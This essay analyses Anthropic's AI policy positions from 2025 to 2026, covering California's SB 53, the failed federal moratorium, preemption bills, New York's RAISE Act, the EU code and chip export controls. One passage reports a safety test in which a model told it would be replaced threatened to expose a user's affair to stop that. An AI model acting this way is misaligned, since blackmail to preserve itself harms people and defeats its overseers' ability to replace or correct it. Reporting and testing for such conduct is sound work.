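How well the law works will depend heavily on the attorney general, since nobody else can seek the fines. In the summer of 2025, California's Department of Justice estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It told the legislature that it could carry out the bill only with additional funding. The final cost may be lower, because the estimate was for a version in which companies reported incidents to the attorney general, and they now report to the Office of Emergency Services. But investigating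 whether a frontier developer has followed its own framework takes technical staff, and without audits the state has to find the evidence itself.

Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with the report it issues for each new model and complain if the two don't match. They can't check incidents or internal use this way, because the reports on both are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

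## Opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

While California's legislature was working on SB 53, Congress was considering a proposal that would have made such laws unenforceable. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, the moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any rule that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That wording seems to spare general laws that also apply to AI companies, such as those against fraud.

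When Congress preempts, or displaces, state law, it usually substitutes a federal rule, but the moratorium contained none.

Republicans used a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps anything unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so Senate Republicans made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Some on the right also opposed the provision, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia. Quartz quoted Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, as saying it was "an open question" whether the provision could stay in the bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

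### Amodei's essay of 5 June 2025

Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times about four weeks before that vote. He began with an experiment in which a user told an Anthropic model that a newer one would soon replace it. The model, which had access to the user's emails, threatened to tell his wife about his affair unless he dropped the plan. Amodei also mentioned reports that a Google model might soon be able to help with cyberattacks. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the blackmail test was "very contrived". The test was contrived, but Amodei only needed it to show that companies discover unwelcome behaviour by testing and that the public depends on them to report it.

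Amodei then granted that the moratorium's supporters were understandably worried that inconsistent state laws would burden companies and weaken America against China. But he objected, as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported, that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". His argument holds even if his forecast is badly wrong, because a ten-year moratorium would still outlast changes that took six years.

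He also wrote that a moratorium without a plan for a federal rule would bring "the worst of both worlds", since states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. Companies' incentives strengthen his case. Those that dislike state laws have a reason to accept a federal law in exchange for relief from them, but much less reason if Congress gives them the relief first.

Instead of the moratorium, Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to write a transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and describe how they planned to reduce the risks they found. They would also have to disclose what they had done in response to the test results to make a model safe. Amodei presented the standard as a way for Congress to learn enough to decide whether it needed to do more.

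Until a federal standard existed, he wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Once Congress adopted a standard, he thought it could supersede them. So in the essay that made Anthropic the best-known corporate opponent of the moratorium, he also accepted preemption and asked for fairly little in return.

Anthropic published a fuller version of the proposal in July 2025. It would require only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and would make it illegal for them to lie about compliance. Anthropic designed it for Congress or a state to adopt, which fits its endorsement of SB 53 two months later.

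### Which position did Anthropic take?

People who assess Anthropic's record on this issue tend to treat three different positions as one. A company can oppose this moratorium because it put nothing in place of state law. It can defend the states' power to regulate AI, including the power to set stricter rules than the federal government. Or it can oppose preemption in general. The table shows Anthropic's position at four points in time.

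| | A freeze with no federal rule | Stricter state safety laws, once a federal law exists | Preemption in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, June 2025 | Opposed | A federal transparency standard could supersede them | Accepted |
| Policy framework, June 2026 | Opposed | A "rigorous" federal law could supersede them | Accepted on that condition |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Not at issue | Federal law would override them on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Accepted |
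| Essay, November 2026 | Not at issue | They should survive | Accepted, at most, for weaker state laws |

Anthropic has consistently opposed freezes on state AI laws, but it has never opposed federal preemption in general, and it did not fully defend the states' power to go further until the end of November 2026. Anyone who praised Amodei's 2025 essay as a defence of the states therefore misread it. Critics who treat any later acceptance of preemption as a betrayal make the same mistake.

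### Credit for the essay, and the objection about audits

The essay was valuable to people worried about catastrophic risk because supporters of the moratorium said state laws would cripple American AI companies, and the head of one such company said he would rather have state laws than no rules at all. The moratorium would have freed Anthropic from SB 53 and similar state laws, so even critics with no trust in the company should count its opposition in its favour.

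Amodei's essay probably made it a little easier for others to reject the claim that the industry needed the moratorium, but it's hard to argue that it did more. Republican opposition was already visible when he wrote it. The final margin was 98 votes, so no single opponent was decisive, although a lopsided vote can hide a closer contest because senators like to join a side that is already winning.

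Free-market writers attacked the essay's proposals as excessive. Mittelsteadt liked the idea of a national transparency rule but thought fifty state versions might "actually make models less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, said that leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits and, in some cases, criminal penalties. He thought the real choice was between a federal rule limited to transparency and intrusive state regimes.

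The main objection from the safety community was that Amodei had asked for too little. In July 2023 he had urged the Senate to require testing and audits at regular checkpoints during training, and to require models to meet set standards before release. The critic who tallied Anthropic's SB 1047 requests pointed out that a law "narrowly focused on transparency" could not include such audits or require companies to follow their own safety policies. The critic added that even a version of SB 1047 with every amendment Anthropic had requested would not fit that description.

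The critic is right about audits. The 2023 testimony concerned federal law and the 2025 phrase concerned state law, but the federal standard Amodei proposed in the same 2025 essay didn't include audits either. He left Congress free to add them later but didn't urge it to. The point about SB 1047 is also fair, because Anthropic's version relied on liability for catastrophes, which isn't transparency. But the claim about safety policies doesn't hold up, because SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed as a transparency law three months after the essay, allows the state to fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework.

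The phrase mattered in practice when California's legislature dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 that August. Anthropic did not complain publicly, and nothing in Amodei's essay gave it a reason to.

But the critic discussed the essay only to attack this one phrase, and gave Anthropic no credit there for opposing the moratorium. That omission matters to the verdict because a ten-year freeze would have blocked every state audit law until 2035. Someone who cares about audits therefore has a strong reason to welcome an essay opposing the freeze, even one that included no call for audits.

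### Did Jack Clark ask for preemption in 2024?

The same critic made a more serious accusation, that in December 2024 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tried to persuade Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to push for federal preemption of state AI laws. The critic relied on unnamed sources and said nobody had reported this before. The critic also wrote, again without naming a source, that during the SB 1047 fight Anthropic's leaders had told staff that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that the company should push only for federal legislation.

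No named person has corroborated the Obernolte claim. Obernolte did go on to co-write the main preemption proposal in the House, but he may well have wanted preemption without Clark's influence. The closest thing to a reply came in October 2026, when Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered a different complaint by saying that "since 2024" the company had held that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". This makes it plausible that Anthropic staff discussed preemption with members of Congress in 2024, but Cimino neither confirmed nor denied the conversation with Obernolte.

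The accusation also omits the most important detail, which is what Clark wanted Congress to enact in exchange for preempting state laws. If he asked for a strong federal law, his private position was roughly the one Cimino later took in public. If he asked for little or nothing, he was working against the argument Amodei would make six months later. Without that detail, the claim is a reason to ask Anthropic what he proposed, but a weak basis for judging the company.

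Cimino's summary also doesn't quite match the public record. In June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard supersede state law, and that standard wasn't very strong compared with what he had called for in his 2023 testimony.

### The executive order and the bills of 2026

After the moratorium failed, Trump tried to get much of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made that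 point within days. But lawsuits and lost funding can discourage legislators. Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 eight days after the order.

The administration then objected even to the modest kind of state law Amodei had recommended. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, had introduced a bill that closely resembled SB 53. It also required child protection plans for some chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A month later the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

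Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated their own draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His complaint is close to Amodei's from the year before. Someone who believes AI could transform the world in two years should also find a three-year freeze too long, unless the federal law adequately replaces what the states would have done.

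Anthropic set out its condition on 10 June, six days after Roll Call's report. CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that the company had asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks". In the policy framework it released that day, Anthropic specified that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal regime met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, which included independent safety tests. This condition was much more demanding than the disclosure rules of 2025, and it brought Anthropic's federal position closer to what Amodei had told the Senate in 2023.

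The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for the people and businesses that use AI.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would override state and local rules in the same three areas. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, named the laws it would displace as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by stopping states and their courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic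 risk. Only the federal government could do that, through a federal court and under a demanding test.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, objected most strongly to this combination. He argued that the draft would take away state courts' power to stop a dangerous model while making the federal power very hard to use, leaving the public less protected than under existing law. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that it would make blocking a dangerous AI harder than it already was. Eight states suing OpenAI were already asking for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. It is unclear whether they will get it, but a law forbidding such orders would be a real loss to anyone who thinks one may be needed.

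Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, measured the draft against Anthropic's own condition for preemption. He judged it weaker than the June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law, including on reporting deadlines and the internal use of models. He concluded that it didn't meet Anthropic's condition and so shouldn't preempt any state law. His argument doesn't depend on distrusting Anthropic, because the company wrote the benchmark he used.

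Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was kinder. In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. He still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways, even though politics had since moved towards stricter rules. He also partly defended its limits on federal power, arguing that if shutting down models were easy, a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse that power. That risk is a good reason to make federal officials go to court, but not to stop states from doing so too. If anything, it counts against giving one administration sole power to enforce the rules.

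Some of the anger about preemption was less consistent, because the FRONTIER Act, which many critics used as their benchmark, would also displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The better complaint was that the public would get too little in exchange. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

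Cimino responded within days. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's ideas for a few offices that had asked for one, and said it left out some of what the company wanted. He thought preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that did not limit anyone's power to regulate. The draft kept state liability law and left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino conceded the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

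Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, and wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" Cimino claimed to want. He also thought Anthropic was bargaining badly, because circulating a bill shows what a company will settle for, and Anthropic was offering preemption to a Republican Congress that might lose power within weeks. The promised revision addresses part of the substance, but it is hard to attribute a clause that stops states from suspending models to imprecise drafting.

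Anthropic was meanwhile giving California rather different advice. On 15 October, the day before the leak, it wrote to Governor Newsom with recommendations for his panel on AI safety rules. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the letter recommended that when a review finds a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it". Because the letter was to a governor about state policy, "the government" most naturally means California's. The draft then circulating in Washington would have taken that power away. Anthropic could reconcile the two by saying that states should act until Congress does, which was its position in 2025, but critics had good reason to want that explanation before the leak.

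### From a ceiling to a floor

The debate changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

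Amodei took much the same position on 30 November, in an essay on what Congress should require of AI companies. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he now wanted federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. Companies that complied would still face ordinary liability for the harm they caused. This goes well beyond Cimino's promise to fix the wording, and it removes Bores's main objections to the October draft's preemption.

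Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Terry was referring to the whole package, most of which did not concern the states.

Amodei changed his position eleven days after Trahan's outline and four weeks after an election that had made a federal ceiling on state law much harder to pass. Anthropic therefore deserves little credit for leading on this point, since it gave up a demand it was unlikely to win. But if Anthropic lobbies for a federal floor in 2027, it will be arguing against technology trade groups that still want a single national standard.

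With a federal floor, courts would also face the difficult question of which state laws are "more protective". Anthropic's letter to Newsom contains a likely test case. The company opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that can shut down a whole model, and argued that disabling a single misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective. If California requires the switch anyway, a developer could argue that the state's rule is merely different from the federal one rather than more protective, so the floor doesn't protect it.

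## New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice

Anthropic was on the same side as most safety critics when it opposed the moratorium and when it endorsed SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a harder case. The state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, a week after Amodei's essay against the moratorium, and Jack Clark soon publicly criticised it. In Europe, Anthropic signed a code of practice for AI developers, but the critic who tallied its SB 1047 requests reported an earlier concern that the company was planning to weaken the code.

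### The bill that New York passed

RAISE was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, which were also SB 1047's two main tests. It imposed duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It exempted universities when they did academic research.

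Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from an unconventional weapon or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included most of a company's own use of a model, so a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous system in-house.

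Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, or of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Besides actual critical harm, the bill listed four kinds of incident:

- a model acting on its own without a user's request
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights
- a critical failure of the developer's controls
- unauthorized use of a model

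Each of these counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to stop a violation. The bill did not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

### Clark's complaints and the sponsor's reply

Clark said Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and the bill had improved, but he still had four concerns. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear. A developer whose safety plan fell short might get no chance to fix it before the state took action. The definition of a safety incident was so wide, and the 72-hour reporting deadline so short, that companies might overwhelm the state with trivial reports. The state could also impose "multi-million dollar fines" for "minor, technical violations", which he called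 "a real risk to smaller companies". He repeated Amodei's view that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency, and said that ideally there would be a single national rule.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that parts of this were misleading or inflammatory. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, and that lobbyists were falsely presenting it as a burden on start-ups. He said courts usually reserved maximum fines for severe violations. Banks and insurers already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, he argued, and RAISE required only a short first report. He thought a right to correct violations before enforcement would make the law "effectively toothless".

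Bores was nearly right about who the bill covered, but it had no test of revenue or headcount, so a smaller company could come under it. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer took on the duties, whatever its size. Few small companies, though, could afford a model that cost $100 million to train unless they bought it out of bankruptcy. The bill also priced computing at average published cloud rates, so a company with a large discount could pass the $100 million threshold after spending somewhat less.

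A third route covered distillation, in which a company uses a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model also counted as a frontier model once its computing cost passed $5 million. This route matters less than it appears to, because the company wasn't a large developer until its total spending passed $100 million. A start-up that only distilled one model for $6 million would have had no obligations under the act.

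Clark's sentence is easiest to defend if "smaller" meant smaller than Google. A young company with little revenue can raise enough money for one $100 million training run, and a $10 million fine would hurt it far more than it would hurt Google. But most readers would take "smaller" to mean an ordinary start-up, and the year before, Amodei had praised the same threshold in SB 1047 for sparing smaller companies.

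The fines also had a precedent in SB 1047, which capped them at 10% and 30% of a model's computing cost. For a $100 million model, those caps come to $10 million and $30 million, the same as in RAISE, and for a more expensive model RAISE's caps were lower. The main difference was that RAISE allowed fines without any harm or imminent threat. A company that lost some test records could therefore, in theory, have faced a large fine. Clark did not mention that the bill required courts to base the amount on the severity of the violation.

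His other objections were better. The bill gave developers no time to correct mistakes, and Bores didn't dispute this but defended the choice. AI agents routinely do things that no user specifically asked for, so the first kind of incident could have caused real confusion. Requiring demonstrable evidence would have excluded most trivial cases, but the bill didn't define how much the risk had to increase. The initial report was due within three days, but it needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description, which a frontier developer can surely write in that time.

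### Did Clark lie?

The critic wrote that Clark had "publicly lied" about the bill, because no smaller company would be affected and he "would have known this".

Clark probably knew about the threshold, since Anthropic had been commenting on drafts. But he lied only if he believed his sentence was false. He may have been thinking of the smaller frontier developers, or he may have seen the $5 million figure for distilled models and misunderstood whom it covered. No direct evidence supports either explanation, and neither excuses a policy chief's carelessness about a bill the legislature had just passed. Still, both are plausible enough that it is fair to call his statement "wrong" and "misleading", but "lied" goes further than the evidence. A forum reader made a similar point to the critic, citing the claim that Clark would have known as an example of where it was hard to tell evidence from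 inference.

The critic's correction also contained an error, though a minor one compared with Clark's. A small company that bought a frontier model outright would have been covered.

Another forum post reproduced the exchange, accused Anthropic of "opposing and misrepresenting" the bill, and told its capabilities researchers to stop working there. "Opposing" overstates what Clark wrote. He listed concerns, whereas the tech industry groups Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called for a veto. But Governor Kathy Hochul still had to decide whether to sign the bill, veto it or negotiate changes, and public criticism from the AI company best known for safety was useful to anyone who wanted a weaker bill.

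Outside the forums, the dispute got little attention. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* mentioned Clark in one sentence of a summary of the lobbying against the bill. It did not examine his claim, though it had already quoted the bill's authors on the $100 million threshold. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained the bill in detail, including the rule about buyers, but did not mention Anthropic. Encode disputed the argument that RAISE would burden start-ups, but attributed it to trade associations and opponents of all regulation.

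### What the governor signed

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025, a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, with an agreement that the legislature would amend it. She called the changes "certain clarifications" in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

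The table compares Clark's objections with that amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Clark's objection | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear key definitions | "Appropriate" safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A published framework on ten listed topics; no release ban | Mostly |
| No chance to correct a faulty plan | No correction period | No correction period in the penalty section | No |
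| Incidents too broadly defined | Four kinds, if they showed increased risk | Actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Mostly |
| 72 hours too short | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Large fines for minor violations | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly |
| Risk to smaller companies | $100 million computing threshold | Fines for these violations only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes |

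Clark therefore got most of what he had asked for, but the amendment also extended the law to some smaller companies that the bill he criticised would have left alone. It dropped the $100 million cost test, so any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must now publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue face no fine for failing to do so, which removes the financial risk Clark described.

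Clark's specific complaints did not include the changes that hurt safety most. Hochul removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the attorney general's express power under the act to seek a court order. Developers now have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or injury, the same gap as in SB 53. These changes fit Clark's general demand for laws limited to transparency, but there is no evidence that Hochul made them because of him. Newsom had already signed SB 53, which she used as a template, and much of the industry was lobbying her. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably did more than Clark's posts to show that a frontier developer would accept the template.

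New York's law improved on California's in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators, unlike California's, can make rules themselves. Anthropic had asked for something similar when it endorsed SB 53. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, which gives it a steadier source of money than California's attorney general has. But New York's law has no whistleblower protections to help the office find violations.

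Anthropic and OpenAI both told the New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for AI policy, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic's support was consistent with Clark's criticism, because the law had changed in most of the ways he wanted. But the result was already settled and OpenAI gave the same support, so it is hard to see what difference Anthropic's support made.

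Lawfare reported that Amodei later cited the RAISE Act, along with SB 53, as an example of Anthropic's efforts to spare smaller companies. The claim is fair for the fines in the final law, but it gives Anthropic generous credit, because the bill already left out nearly all small companies when Clark called it a risk to them.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted a code of practice that gives developers one way to show they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

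The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers must write a safety framework, report to the regulator on each model, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents within days. The chapter calls for more outside evaluation than SB 53 or either version of RAISE.

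Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign the European code of practice. OpenAI had said the same ten days earlier, Meta had refused, and xAI later agreed only to the safety chapter.

The critic's account of the preceding months is much less flattering. Citing unnamed sources, the critic reported that in May 2025 someone had raised a concern with members of Anthropic's board and of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. The concern was that Anthropic planned to coordinate with other leading AI companies "in an attempt to weaken or kill the code". The critic also reported that European policymakers and non-profit staff had heard Anthropic's representatives argue privately against mandatory safety frameworks, using the same talking points as OpenAI.

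Even if the sources are reliable, the first report describes only a worry about a plan. It doesn't establish that Anthropic carried the plan out, which drafts it objected to or what it wanted removed. Yet by the end of the same post, the critic was listing lobbying against the code among Anthropic's "unambiguously bad actions", without having justified the move from a reported worry to a stated fact.

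The report about private meetings could be more damaging, because in July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislature that frontier developers should have to adopt safety plans. If its staff later told European officials the opposite, it was saying different things to different governments. But the critic gave no date for the meetings, and the phrase "compulsory safety frameworks" is ambiguous. It might mean a requirement to have a safety plan, which Anthropic has publicly supported, or official standards for the plan's contents, which it has openly resisted.

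Anthropic's signature doesn't disprove either report. A company can try to weaken a code in May and still sign the final version in July, and with the AI Act already law, signing may have been the easiest way to comply. Still, the final code kept its safety framework and outside evaluations, so any attempt to stop the code failed, and Anthropic accepted stricter commitments than it had been willing to ask of American states. Comparing the public drafts shows what the experts softened, but not who asked for each change.

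Other safety critics seem rarely to have taken up the accusation about Europe, and they gave Anthropic little credit for signing the code of practice. The critic who made the accusation wrote about Europe months after Anthropic's announcement without mentioning it.

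## Support for export controls on AI chips

Safety critics complained that Anthropic asked for too little regulation in California, New York and the European Union. On AI chip sales to China, however, Anthropic has asked the US government for stricter limits than the Trump administration was willing to keep. Members of the safety community disagree about whether an American lead in AI makes a catastrophe less likely, so this position was not easy for them all to praise.

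### What the controls restrict

US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China and other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them.

Chips are the part of AI development that a government can most easily restrict. Developers train a frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips and need more to run the finished model for users. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A good idea for training models can reach a rival within months, through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, but a chip factory takes years to build and depends on machines that very few companies can make.

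The government's first attempt at controls, in 2022, left a gap. Officials capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could never legally sell China the H100, the standard American chip of that generation, so it sold the H800, which had slower connections. Dario Amodei later said Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models in ways that got around this handicap. The government banned the H800 in October 2023 but still allowed sales of the H20, which is poor for training but good for inference.

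### Amodei's answer to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek reported that training the underlying model, V3, had cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that the chip controls had failed or no longer mattered. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more.

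He starts from the observation that spending more on training reliably produces a better model. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into training better models, because those are worth so much more. If last year's $100 million model now costs $25 million, a company with $100 million to spend will spend it on a better model, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips.

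On those numbers, DeepSeek had done roughly what Amodei would have expected of a good company. A year of ordinary progress would cut costs three- or fourfold, and he estimated that V3 was worse than the American models by a factor of about two, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. The $6 million covered only one training run, and DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

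Amodei expected AI that was "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last because AI systems can help build better ones. Amodei thought only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $100 billion.

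The economic half of the argument is stronger. It explains why very cheap models and very expensive data centres appeared at the same time. It can also be tested, since a Chinese company that led the field for a long time with far fewer chips would refute it.

The political half of Amodei's argument is less developed. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that he offered readers a choice between domination by an all-powerful American AI and domination by a Chinese one. He also wrote nothing in the essay about using an American lead to make AI safer. Someone who read only the essay could reasonably have taken him for an ordinary China hawk with unusually good technical knowledge.

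ICLE, a law and economics think tank, pointed out that the argument also depends on timing. If transformative AI comes within two or three years, the controls could greatly limit China's ability to use it. If it takes much longer, China may have its own chips by then, and may have built them sooner because it couldn't buy American ones. Amodei largely accepted this, telling an interviewer that China probably would catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he called that timescale "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

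In a forum discussion of the essay, one objection was that China could steal the first very powerful models almost at once, so the US would never have them to itself. The best reply was that China might still lack the chips to run a stolen model at a useful scale. If so, the controls matter at least as much for inference as for training, which strengthens Amodei's case for banning the H20 too.

### A lead as time for caution

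Amodei gave the missing safety argument a few days later in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Schneider pointed out that the safety community, including Amodei, had warned about races for years, and asked how he had come to support the controls.

Amodei replied that he still feared a race, especially a close one. He argued that if the US and China were level at every stage, neither could stop, whatever the danger, but a country with a lead would have a choice. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, and suggested that the US might then spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

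He described two ways to get such a lead. A country can speed up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or hold back its rival, which doesn't have that drawback. He thought the US would need to do some of both, and admitted that the plan "may be futile".

He doubted that a treaty would achieve much. He thought the US should try to cooperate with China, but as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. He thought an agreement might make things 10% safer, which he would gladly accept. He believed that only a convincing demonstration that AI threatened every country would achieve more, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing one was their "number one task."

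Amodei also agreed with opponents of safety laws that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, calling the argument "absolutely correct". Supporters of those laws might regret this concession.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule governed who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could use them and how they had to secure them. It put countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries and strict controls on adversaries such as China. It also covered the weights of advanced models.

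Anthropic wanted the new administration to keep and tighten the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported in March that the company had asked the government to close the H20 "loophole". Anthropic also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before they could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

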